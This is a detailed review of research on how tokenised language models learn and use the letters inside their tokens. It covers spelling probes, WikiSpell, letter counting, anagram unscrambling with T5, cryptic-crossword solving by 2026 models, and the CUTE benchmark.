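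A model may need little spelling information to predict ordinary text. Itzhak and Levy trained one copy of RoBERTa-Large from embeddings that already contained each token's spelling and another from random embeddings. After the first 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, their prediction errors never differed by more than 0.01. Either the model quickly learns the spelling it needs or it makes little use of the extra information. The result may depend on the method, since *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports gains on standard benchmarks from another way of adding letters to embeddings.

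### WikiSpell

A probe of the embedding table can miss spelling information that is stored in later layers. WikiSpell, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, instead tests how well a whole model can spell. The input is a word from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and the correct output is the same word with its letters separated by spaces. An answer counts as correct only if every letter is right.

Liu and colleagues sorted the words by how often they occur in a large collection of web text. They drew 1,000 test words from each of five bands: the most common 1%, the next 9%, the next 10%, the 10% after that, and the rarest half, which includes words that never occur in the collection. They then fine-tuned T5 and ByT5, a byte-level relative of T5, on other words. They describe the training set as having 10,000 words, but mention 1,000 examples when they discuss the results. Half of the training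 words came from the rarest band, and the other half were sampled so that common words were more likely to be chosen.

They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In the first, they froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, which had to extract the spelling from what the encoder had retained from pre-training. In the second, they trained the whole model. They also tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained mainly on English, with 20 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of English words that the largest version of each model spelled correctly.

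| Word frequency | T5-XXL, frozen encoder | T5-XXL, full fine-tuning | ByT5-XXL, frozen encoder | ByT5-XXL, full fine-tuning | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 66 | 68 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–10% | 69 | 85 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| 10–20% | 73 | 91 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| 20–30% | 68 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Bottom 50% | 65 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 99 |

With a frozen encoder, T5-XXL correctly spells 66% of the most common English words and 65% of the rarest. Full fine-tuning raises its accuracy on the rarest words to 90%, but on the most common words only to 68%.

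The difference comes from how T5 splits words. It represents 87% of the most common words as single tokens. The test words don't appear in the fine-tuning data, so their tokens hardly ever appear there either, and T5 can't learn the letters in those tokens by practising on other words. Rare words consist of smaller pieces that many words share, so T5 can learn the letters of a piece such as "omato" from any training word that contains it. If the 13% of common words that T5 splits also reached 90% after fine-tuning, the single-token words would be at about 65%, having gained almost nothing.

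Larger T5 models spell better. With a frozen encoder, the version with 250 million parameters spells 14% of the most common words correctly, compared with 66% for T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. The smallest ByT5 in the comparison spells 97%. More English training data can't explain ByT5's advantage, because it was trained on more than 100 languages and on roughly 70 times less English text than T5.

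PaLM's near-perfect score shows that a character-blind model can learn the spelling of almost every English word from ordinary training text. Liu and colleagues call this the "spelling miracle". A smaller PaLM with 8 billion parameters spells 84% of the most common words but only 62% to 71% of the words in the less common frequency bands. T5 shows the opposite pattern after full fine-tuning, spelling the most common words least accurately. Common words may be harder to spell because they are single tokens, but models also have more chances to learn them because they appear more often in training. T5 and PaLM differ in too many ways to tell why the first effect is stronger in T5 and the second in PaLM.

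PaLM 540B is less reliable in other languages. It spells 99% of Finnish words, 98% of Russian and Chinese words and 96% of Korean words, but only 89% of Arabic and 63% of Thai words. ByT5-XXL reaches 99% in all of these languages, even with a frozen encoder. PaLM's results are probably weaker because it had little text in those languages from which to learn how tokens are spelled.

### Letter knowledge appears late and suddenly

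In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when a model learns about letters during training. They used an artificial language so that they could control all the evidence the model received. Its vocabulary had a token for each letter and digit, and one for each of between 256 and 32,768 invented words. The words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and all words in a given version of the language had the same length. Each sentence was 16 of these words in random order.

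One study trained a model with 10 million parameters on 19 tasks together. Twelve of the tasks required knowledge of letters, such as deleting every occurrence of a particular letter or writing the whole sentence backwards. The other seven, such as reversing the order of the words, did not. If a task changed a word, the tokeniser split the result into single letters. For example, deleting r from the one-token word "qrxt" gave q + x + t. The model could learn which letters a token contained only from many such pairs of inputs and outputs.

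Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer, while the word tasks were easier to learn and depended less on vocabulary size. Wider models learned sooner. With four-letter words, Cosma and colleagues recorded the training step at which accuracy on the letter tasks first passed 0.5%:

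| Model size | 8,192 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | not within 750,000 steps | not within 750,000 steps |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

The proposed explanation comes from percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join into one connected network. Here, the network's points are tokens and letters, with a line for every link the model has learned, such as the link between "qrxt" and r. At first the lines form small clusters. Once there are enough lines, most of the clusters quickly join up, and the theory predicts that the model will then start to generalise. For words of a fixed length, the number of steps required should grow with the square root of the vocabulary size.

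Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the rise by a factor of about 1.41. The factors in the table are close to this prediction, at 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the larger one. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their training curves by this rule, the curves for different vocabularies rose at the same point. They conclude that learning the letters of a token is like learning any other fact that people rarely write down because everyone knows it.

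The scoring probably makes the rise look more sudden than it is, because an answer counted only if it was entirely correct. If an answer has sixteen four-letter words, a model that gets each letter right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 letters right about 0.1% of the time. At 99% per letter, that rises to 53%. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure affects the curves, but they point to earlier work in which less strict measures changed direction at the same moment.

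We also can't infer from the step counts when a large commercial model learns to spell. Random words have no grammatical endings, sounds or typing errors, so this model lacked most of the evidence that real text provides. But real text also contains many rare tokens, which makes learning harder. When Cosma and colleagues built the same tasks from Wikipedia sentences and used the tokenisers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, the small model failed to learn the letter tasks during training.

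### Spelling a token out loud

A model that has learned which letters a token contains may still fail at some tasks that require them. Models often spell words correctly but fail to insert or swap letters. Benchmarks such as CUTE measure this gap. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for the reason inside LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber, which each have about 7 billion parameters. They gave each model three examples of spelled-out words and then asked it to spell single tokens of at least five letters.

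LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and Amber spelled 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters. Their embeddings didn't contain enough information to explain how well they spelled. For every model except Amber, a probe could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell steadily for the second to fifth letters. With Amber's embeddings, the probe did poorly even on the first letter.

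Hiraoka and Inui then applied the probe to each later layer, at the position where the model was about to write the next letter. Accuracy rose sharply at one point, which they call the "breakthrough". In LLaMA3-8B it came a little under halfway through the layers. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer also drew most strongly on the token being spelled. The models therefore seem to retrieve most of the letters during the task instead of reading them straight from the embedding.

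However, the comparison between the embedding and the later layers is somewhat unfair. The embedding probe had only the token, whereas the probes on later layers could also use the letters the model had already written. The next letter of "libert" is much easier to guess after "l i b e r". A probe will also naturally succeed near the last layer, where the model is about to output the letter.

Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that contributed most to the correct letter at each position. Accuracy fell only a little when they did this for the first and second letters, but considerably more for the third and later ones. This fits the idea that the first letters depend more on the embedding, while later letters depend more on processing inside the model. They conclude that spelling a word forwards is a specific skill that won't automatically carry over to tasks such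 as spelling it backwards, although they didn't test those tasks.

### Encoded early, suppressed late

When a model spells a word, each letter it writes becomes a separate token that it can use in the next step, but it has no such tokens when it must count letters in a single step. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, together with the instruction-tuned version of each. It used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model had to give the answer as the next token. The correct answer was equally often one, two or three.

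The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

Yet the models contained the information needed for the right answer. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words they hadn't been trained on. At most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time, even for words whose letters the model itself had miscounted. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy exceeded 90% on individual tokens in the early layers and 80% at the last token of the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy fell below 80%. Some information is therefore lost along the way, but not enough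 to explain answers at chance level.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answer goes wrong in about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. This technique applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer is most probable at that stage. The last layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 points in LLaMA 3.2-3B. They interpret this as suppression, in which a few late components override a correct answer that the model has already computed.

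They also intervened directly, with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as one asking for the number of a's in "apple", and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt that has a different answer, such as the number of a's in "ada".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one component with its saved output from the first.
4. Measure how far this moves the model back towards the clean prompt's answer.

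If Δ is the score the model gives to the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two alternatives, the effect of a component is

restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

A value of one means that the component fully restores the clean result, and a negative value means that it shifts the output away from the correct answer. Attention heads move information between positions, but no single head specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is consistent with the logit lens results.

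This is good evidence that the models hold more information about letters than their answers suggest. The evidence that they work out the correct count and then suppress it is weaker. A probe trained on thousands of labelled words may itself learn to compute a count from scattered information about letters, which the model might never do. The logit-lens analysis also covered only prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so a wrong answer was bound to rank first by the last layer. A stronger test would be to switch off the late components and see whether the model then counts correctly.

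Datta and colleagues found letter information in the earliest layers, while Hiraoka and Inui found little beyond the first letter in the embeddings, probably because their probes had different tasks. Hiraoka and Inui's probe had to name the letter at a particular position, while Datta and colleagues' had to count letters, which doesn't require knowing their order. Earlier results fit this pattern. Kaushal and Mahowald got high scores when testing whether a letter was present, and SpellingBee got low scores when it had to put the letters in order. Embeddings thus seem to hold much clearer information about which letters a token contains than about where they are.

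Datta and colleagues tested for late suppression only in models of up to 9 billion parameters, which read single English words and had to answer without writing any intermediate text. Within that range, neither larger size nor instruction tuning removed the pattern. Newer reasoning models avoid the problem by writing the letters out before they answer. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) observed this in DeepSeek-R1, which often used tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as its non-reasoning counterpart. When they reduced the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, its accuracy fell sharply.

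## Unscrambling letters with T5 and its successors

Unscrambling a word takes more than knowing how tokens are spelled. To get from "etalp" to an English word, a model has to:

1. recover the letters from the tokens of the jumble,
2. hold them as an unordered collection, because their order in the input means nothing,
3. search for a word that uses each of them exactly once, and
4. write that word.

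Tokenisation makes the first and third steps harder. With the invented vocabulary from the "petals" example, "etalp" becomes et + al + p, so the model must have learned which letters "et" and "al" contain. To check whether "petal" fits, it must also have learned the letters of "petal", a token that doesn't appear in the input. Writing the answer is easier, since a common word is often a single token.

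In one respect, though, unscrambling requires less than spelling does. Let c(x) be a list of 26 numbers that records how often each letter of the alphabet occurs in a string x. These counts add up across tokens:

c(etalp) = c(et) + c(al) + c(p)

A word w is a solution exactly when its letter counts match those of the scrambled string, c(w) = c(etalp). The order of the letters within each token, which embeddings seem to record poorly, doesn't affect this calculation, so a model that spells badly might still unscramble short words. But an error in any one token's letter counts is enough to make the comparison wrong.

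The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of letters. Five different letters have 5! = 120 orders, and the ten letters of "corruption", in which r and o each occur twice, have 907,200. A computer program can avoid trying them all by sorting the letters of every dictionary word in advance, filing "petal" under "aelpt", and then looking up the sorted jumble. A language model that can't run code has no such index and must rely on associations or on trying out candidates.

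Some jumbles also have several solutions, such as "etalp", which can be rearranged into petal, plate, pleat or leapt. If a test accepts only "petal", a model that picks one of the four at random will fail three times out of four without making a spelling error. The sample question for the unscrambling task in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has the same problem, since "ormf" could be "form" or "from". The task's description treats using the right letters and producing a real word as separate abilities, which helps to locate a failure. The anagram game in *TextGames* (2025) gives the letters as a list and requires a valid English word of a certain length, so the model largely avoids having to split tokens into letters.

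### GPT-3's scrambling tasks

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on five letter tasks. Each task used 10,000 of the most frequent English words with 5 to 14 letters. The prompt contained zero, one or 100 solved examples followed by a distorted word, and the model had to write the original. The table shows the percentage of words it got right.

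| Task | Example | 0 examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
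| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

OpenAI's researchers pointed out that GPT-3's tokens cover about 0.7 words on average, so the model has to work out which letters they contain. They also noted that the rotation and unscrambling tasks require a search, because the distorted word doesn't fully determine the original.

Judging by the scores, search probably isn't the main problem. Reversing a word has only one possible result, yet GPT-3 almost never managed it. Undoing a rotation of "lyinevitab" leaves ten candidates, compared with 24 for the free letters of "opponent", but GPT-3 scored nearly the same on both tasks. It did best when symbols separated the letters, which forces the tokeniser to cut the word into very small pieces. This is what we would expect if hidden letters were a large part of the difficulty, but the comparison isn't clean because the letters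 in that task are already in the right order.

Some of the successes on the easier unscrambling task were trivial. If the first two and last two letters of a five-letter word stay in place, the middle letter must stay too, so the "scrambled" word is unchanged. The researchers found such cases, for example "kayak = kayak", when they checked whether the test material had leaked into the training data. Removing them made the tasks harder.

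### T5 and cryptic crosswords

GPT-3 learned these tasks from examples in its prompt. The most detailed study of T5 instead used fine-tuning, mainly on British cryptic crosswords. A cryptic clue contains a definition of the answer and wordplay that describes how to build it from letters or smaller words. For example, *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (Rozner, Potts and Mahowald, 2021) gives the clue "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)". The definition is "a language model", "confused" signals an anagram of "Bret", and the number is the length of the answer, BERT. Other clues use the initials of several words, hide the answer across a word boundary (BERT in "somber text"), or combine several operations. The solver isn't told where the definition ends and the wordplay begins.

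Rozner, Potts and Mahowald collected 142,380 clues from 5,518 puzzles that *The Guardian* published between 1999 and 2020. There are only 55,783 different answers, so the same answer often has several clues. A model could therefore do well by remembering similar clues, and the way of dividing the data matters a great deal. They used three divisions:

- A random split puts 60% of the clues in the training set and 20% in each of two test sets, so the same answer can occur in all three.
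- A disjoint split keeps all clues with the same answer in the same set.
- A word-initial disjoint split keeps all answers with the same first two letters in the same set. This stops T5 from learning "abdicate" in training and then getting credit for "abdicates" in the test.

The researchers fine-tuned T5-base, a small version of the model, and compared it with three simpler methods. One looked up the first and last words of the clue in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Another found the most similar training clues and returned their answers. The third was an existing solver with hand-written rules for anagrams, initials and other wordplay. For each clue, they discarded candidates of the wrong length and checked whether the best remaining one was correct.

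| Method | Random split | Word-initial disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Most similar clues | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| T5-base | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| T5-base with extra training tasks | 21.8% | 6.5% |

Most of T5's success on the random split was due to test answers that also appeared in the training set. It solved only 2.8% of the test clues in that split whose answers weren't in the training set. The hand-written rules don't depend on training clues and did equally well on both splits.

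In *Cryptonite*, Efrat, Shaham and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in 523,114 clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*. T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, solved 56.2% of the test clues on a random split but only 7.6% when the test answers were absent from training. The rule-based solver got 8.4% and 8.6% respectively. Human experts can solve even very hard clues with nearly 100% accuracy. Efrat and colleagues mentioned that T5's tokeniser might lose information that many clues require, but they didn't test this.

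### Teaching T5 the parts of the task

The last row of the table above comes from what Rozner and colleagues call a curriculum. They first fine-tuned T5 on simpler tasks that resemble parts of a cryptic clue, then moved on to the real clues while returning to the simpler tasks from time to time. Most of the extra material came from about 2.5 million American crossword clues, which are usually plain definitions. For the answer "petal", the tasks looked like this:

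- **Definition:** "flower part (5)"
- **Definition and jumble:** "etalp flower part (5)", with the jumble at either end
- **Jumble alone:** "etalp (5)"
- **Anagram:** "confusingly plate (5)", made from 13,535 sets of letters that each form at least two dictionary words

The results below are for one of the random split's test sets. The right-hand column covers only clues that a program identified as anagrams.

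| Extra tasks | All clues | Anagram clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| Definition | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Definition and jumble | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Definition; definition and jumble | 20.2% | 24.0% |
| Definition; jumble alone | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Definition; anagram | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Definition; definition and jumble; anagram | 20.1% | 27.1% |

Training T5 on definitions barely improved its performance on anagram clues, while training it on jumbled letters helped a lot. T5 can therefore learn something useful about letters despite its tokeniser. The jumbles helped most when paired with a definition, as in a real clue, but training only on that combined task made T5 worse at cryptic clues overall.

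On the word-initial disjoint split, the best curriculum raised accuracy from 1.1% to 6.5%. Better wordplay may not account for the whole gain. The American clues have about 250,000 different answers, and Rozner and colleagues note that training on them makes T5 more likely to output words that are missing from the cryptic training set. T5 was still slightly less accurate than the hand-written rules, although its ten best candidates included the answer for 20.0% of clues, compared with 14.5% for the rules.

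The curriculum had a similar effect on T5-Large with the *Cryptonite* clues. It raised accuracy from 10.9% to 19.9% when test answers were new, and from 4.9% to 12.8% on a word-initial disjoint split. (The 10.9% is from Rozner and colleagues' repeat of the original experiment.) It didn't help on the random split, probably because T5 could already do well by remembering answers.

### The length of the answer

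The number at the end of a clue, which gives the answer's length, allowed another test of what T5 knows about letters. Rozner and colleagues looked at T5's ten best candidates for each clue before discarding any. When the clue included the number, the share of candidates with the right length rose from 16.2% to 48.5%, and the share with the right number of words rose from 74.1% to 97.9%.

The result for word counts is more convincing, but producing the right number of words requires little knowledge of letters. T5 only has to learn that "(4,6)" means the answer contains a space, and its tokens mark where words begin. About 83% of the answers are single words, so a model that always gave one word would have had the right word count more often than T5 did without such numbers.

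The result for length suggests that T5 has learned roughly how many letters its tokens contain, but T5 could instead have linked "(5)" to particular answers. The method that returned the answers to similar clues got the length right 85.3% of the time with no knowledge of spelling, because it treated "(5)" as one more word to match. T5-Large also used the number in *Cryptonite*, where its accuracy fell from 7.6% to 4.9% without it.

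### Unscrambling on its own

A cryptic clue combines so many difficulties that it is hard to tell why a model got one wrong. Rozner and colleagues therefore also trained T5-base on unscrambling alone, using about 180,000 American clues whose answers were dictionary words of 4 to 14 letters. In one version of the task, the input was only the scrambled answer, such as "etalp", and in the other it also included the definition, as in "etalp | flower part".

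| Split and input | Best answer correct | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random, jumble only | 63.8% | 91.6% |
| Random, jumble and definition | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Word-initial disjoint, jumble only | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| Word-initial disjoint, jumble and definition | 12.4% | 24.4% |

On the random split, the same answer can occur in both training and test data. T5 may have been trained to turn "tepla" and "lapet" into "petal" before it is tested on "etalp". It still has to link the new jumble's different tokens to the same word, so its 63.8% accuracy is a real achievement. But rough information about the letters may be enough to pick out one of the answers from training. On the word-initial disjoint split, T5 is tested on "petal" only if no training answer begins with "pe", and its accuracy falls to 3.7%.

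Adding the definition on the random split raises the score for the best answer by almost 16 points but leaves the top-ten score unchanged. This suggests that T5 had usually found the word already and that the definition helped to rank it first. For "etalp", only a definition can show whether the expected answer is "petal" or "plate". Part of the gap between 63.8% and 91.6% must come from jumbles with more than one solution, although Rozner and colleagues don't report how much.

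On the disjoint split, adding the definition also doubles the top-ten score, so T5 finds correct answers that it missed when given only the letters. Some of these may come from the definition alone, since "flower part" suggests "petal" even without the jumbled letters. A test with only the definition would have shown how often this happens.

Rozner and colleagues tested whether T5 might be unable to write words that it had never written during fine-tuning. They trained it to copy its input under a disjoint split, and it scored 100%, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But copying is much easier than unscrambling because every output token is already in the input. T5 can copy "petal" by repeating one token without knowing any of its letters, whereas to unscramble "petal" from et + al + p, it has to choose a token that isn't in the input.

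### Changing the names in anagram clues

Another experiment tested whether T5 uses the letters in a cryptic clue or just guesses from the definition. Rozner and colleagues found 27 test clues in which the solver has to rearrange a first name, such as "Bret" to get the answer BERT. They changed each clue in two ways, ten times each. One change scrambled the name, for example turning "Bret" into "Treb", which shouldn't matter to a solver who uses the letters. The other replaced it with a different name of the same length, such as "John", which leaves the definition intact but makes the wordplay useless.

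T5 solved 33.3% of the original clues, 25.2% of those with a scrambled name and 7.0% of those with a different name. It probably did not rely only on the definition, because replacing the name would then have done little harm. It probably did not only remember the original wording either, because scrambling the name should then have hurt about as much as replacing it. T5 also built its answers from the letters it was given. The average letter match between its candidates and the name in the clue was 51.2% for original names, 51.0% for scrambled names and 31.4% for different names.

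This is the best evidence in the study that T5 uses letters, but it comes from very few clues. The first score, a third of 27 clues, represents only nine correct answers, and three more or fewer would have moved it by 11 points. The clues also came from the random split, where T5 had often seen the answers before.

### How robust was T5?

Rozner and colleagues concluded that T5 was "quite robust to character-level challenges" and could unscramble words under an appropriate split. They thought this might surprise readers who expected the task to require a model that reads single characters. The results on the random split, the name experiment and the gains from practising with jumbles all support their conclusion, because a model with no information about the letters in its tokens couldn't have produced these results.

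The same study also supports the less favourable conclusion that T5 may have learned to recognise particular words from rough clues to their letters, without learning a procedure that works for any word. If so, the 3.7% is the better measure of its ability to unscramble. This interpretation fits T5's poor spelling of common words, which fine-tuning on other words did little to improve. In training on the disjoint split, T5 never had to write most of the tokens that begin the test answers, so it had little chance to learn their letters there.

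But the disjoint split creates a difficulty unrelated to tokenisation. During fine-tuning, T5 learns which words tend to be answers, and none of them begin with "pe". If "plate" was in the training set and "petal" in the test set, training would favour "plate" as the answer to "etalp", which would be marked wrong even though it uses the right letters. Alternative solutions can't explain the whole drop, since the expected word was in the top ten only 12.5% of the time. A learned preference for word openings seen in training could explain more of it, and a character-level model might develop the same preference.

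Rozner and colleagues didn't train a byte-level model on the same two splits, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If its score had also fallen to about 4%, hidden letters couldn't be the main cause of T5's failure, but if it had stayed near its score on the random split, they would be the most likely cause. Another option is to separate the letters in the input. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022), which is mainly about a training method for T5, also tested GPT-3 on scrambled words with hyphens between the letters.

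### Later models and anagrams

Larger models soon did much better, especially when they had context. According to *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 could restore whole sentences almost perfectly even when all the letters within each word had been scrambled. Other strong models had varying success when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but struggled when all the letters moved. The rest of the sentence narrows down the likely words, much as the definition did for T5. But nearly every word was scrambled, so GPT-4 must also have recovered a good deal from the letters.

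Unscrambling single words without context remained difficult for many models. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models on two versions of the task. One rotated the letters, as in "remo" for "more", and the other put them in random order. GPT-4 Turbo did best on both. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 8-billion one, and adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably improve results.

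Both Llama models did worse on longer words, and worst on those of 12 to 18 letters. Chai and colleagues attribute this to flaws in tokenisation. They may be right, but longer words also have more letters to track and far more possible orders, so they would be harder even for a model that received every letter separately. Multiple solutions are a less likely explanation, because long words have fewer anagrams than short ones.

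Progress on cryptic clues was slower at first. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system by Andrews and Witteveen that used a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters to propose 20 answers to each *Cryptonite* clue. The most frequent proposal was correct for 25.5% of 200 test clues, while T5-Large had solved 7.6% of the full test set. The score rose to 32.5% when another model wrote short Python programs to check the wordplay, but the programs brought no improvement on a separate set of 200 clues.

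### Cryptic crosswords in 2026

By late 2026, the best reasoning models could solve complete cryptic crosswords. Chatterjee's system, Darmok, entered the *Times* Crossword Championship in London on 10 October 2026, outside the official prize standings. It solved all 210 clues in seven puzzles and finished each round faster than every human competitor. Darmok combines several models with dictionaries and lists of past answers, so its score doesn't measure what a language model can do alone.

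Chatterjee then gave the seven championship puzzles to individual models, each puzzle in a single prompt, and repeated this three times. The puzzles were newer than any of the models' training data.

| Model | Perfect puzzles (of 21) | Correct clues (of 630) | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 570 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 509 | 1 | 120 |
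| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 450 | 0 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 471 | 12 | 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 488 | 89 | 53 |

Most of the top four models' failures were unrelated to letters. A safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 twice, and most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from running out of time. In six runs, Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly went over the same one or two clues until it reached its output limit, and it returned nothing. With the limit doubled, seven of its nine attempts at the three hardest puzzles were perfect.

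Chatterjee doesn't say whether the models could use tools in these runs. A model that can run code could check an anagram exactly, so these scores may not measure how well the models handle letters unaided. A whole puzzle also gives more help than the single clues Rozner and colleagues used, because each answer supplies letters for the answers that cross it.

Chatterjee's tests on single clues are closer to the T5 experiments. The models were given 463 clues from 16 *Times* puzzles, without crossing letters or word lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70.6% within 90 seconds, and Claude Fable 5 solved 79.5% within 150 seconds. On many of the remaining clues, the models ran out of time. Gemini was right on 98.5% of the clues it answered, and Claude on 95.0%. In the 2021 studies, T5 never got above 20% on clues with new answers. Those studies used different clues, but the gap is too large for that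 difference to explain.

Crossing letters made the clues much easier. In another test on the same puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 56% of clues when given one letter of the answer and 94% when given three. Part of this improvement came from word lists, because the prompt included all matching dictionary words when there were 100 or fewer.

Before answering, these models write a long chain of reasoning in which they can spell words letter by letter and test candidate answers. Asking them to explain the wordplay in their final answer also made their answers more reliable. When Chatterjee dropped this request, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the clues in time, but only 90.1% of its answers were correct, down from 98.5%.

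Some of the remaining mistakes may have little to do with hidden letters. For "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)", the two main models in an early version of Darmok both proposed "reposited". It uses exactly the letters of "ropes tied", but the answer was "redeposit", which fits the definition better. In another clue, the solver had to replace the s in "contest" with an x to get "context". In two runs, Gemini 4 Argon found the right starting word and replacement, but answered "contest".

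## Benchmarks of letter-level ability

Cryptic clues test vocabulary and search as well as letter-level ability, so researchers have also built tests from operations that most people find trivial, such as deleting one letter from a word.

For such a test to be fair, a program should be able to mark the answers, which is easiest when only one string is correct. The researchers also need to know how the tokeniser cuts the test words, because single-token words hide the most letters. And they need to allow for guessing. A coin flip answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so 70% on such a task is a weaker result than 70% on a task that requires the model to write out a string. Rescaling makes the two easier to compare:

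score above chance = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a yes-or-no task, 70% becomes 0.4, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A low score on a letter-level task may only mean that the model didn't follow the instruction. Testing the same operation on the words of a sentence is a good check, since the tokens mark nearly every word boundary. A model that can delete a word from a sentence but not a letter from a word can follow an instruction to delete.

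LMentry (Efrat, Honovich and Levy, 2023) was an early collection of tasks that are trivial for people. Some involve letters, such as writing the first or last letter of a word, or writing any word that contains a given letter. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) argue in *CUTE* that success on first letters is weak evidence of spelling ability, because models can also learn first letters from alliteration and acronyms. Writing a word that contains a given letter has the same weakness, since any word that starts with the letter will do. Hiraoka and Inui's results support this objection, since even the worst-spelling model they tested nearly always got the first letter right.

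### CUTE

Most letter tasks in CUTE (Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation) require knowing every letter of a word. Edman and colleagues tested 13 freely available models on it, with 7 to 132 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Command-R+. Each prompt contained four solved examples and ended where the answer had to begin, so the model had little room to spell the word out first.

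The simplest tasks are spelling ("cow" becomes "c o w") and inverse spelling, which turns the separated letters back into a word. In the containment task, the model must determine whether a word contains a certain letter, or whether a sentence contains a certain word. In the similarity task, it picks which of two candidates is closer to a given word, either in spelling or in meaning. For example, if the word is "petal" and the candidates are "metal" and "flower", "metal" is closer in spelling because it differs by only one letter, while "flower" is closer in meaning.

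The remaining four tasks change a string. The examples here are made up, but follow the rules of the benchmark:

| Operation | On letters | On words |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add x after every e in "there": thexrex | Add "big" after every "the" in "the dog saw the cat": the big dog saw the big cat |
| Deletion | Delete every e: thr | Delete every "the": dog saw cat |
| Substitution | Replace every e with a: thara | Replace every "the" with "a": a dog saw a cat |
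| Swapping | Swap t and r: rhete | Swap "dog" and "cat": the cat saw the dog |

The sentences have 3 to 10 words, so that they contain about as many words as the test words contain letters.

Most of the models spelled very well and did only slightly worse on inverse spelling. They could also usually tell whether a sentence contained a word, but were much worse at telling whether a word contained a letter, even though a model that can write "c o w" has in some sense all the information it needs. In the similarity task, all but one of the models chose the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time. When the question was about spelling, only Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models did better than chance. Edman and colleagues tried several wordings of this question, including a plain "closer in spelling", and the results hardly changed.

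The largest gaps appeared when the models had to change a string. Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 72.8 percentage points lower when inserting letters than when inserting words. It did much better at deleting letters, getting 72% correct. Edman and colleagues thought larger models might soon manage deletion and substitution, but that insertion and swapping would need more than scale.

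A second experiment makes it less likely that part of the gap comes from models being reluctant to write non-words such as "thexrex". Edman and colleagues repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants, such as "fxqg", which tokenisers cut into much smaller pieces (1.6 letters per token, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words). The correct answers were still nonsense, but the models did as well as before or better on every task except inverse spelling, where they sometimes filled in vowels to make a real word, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer".

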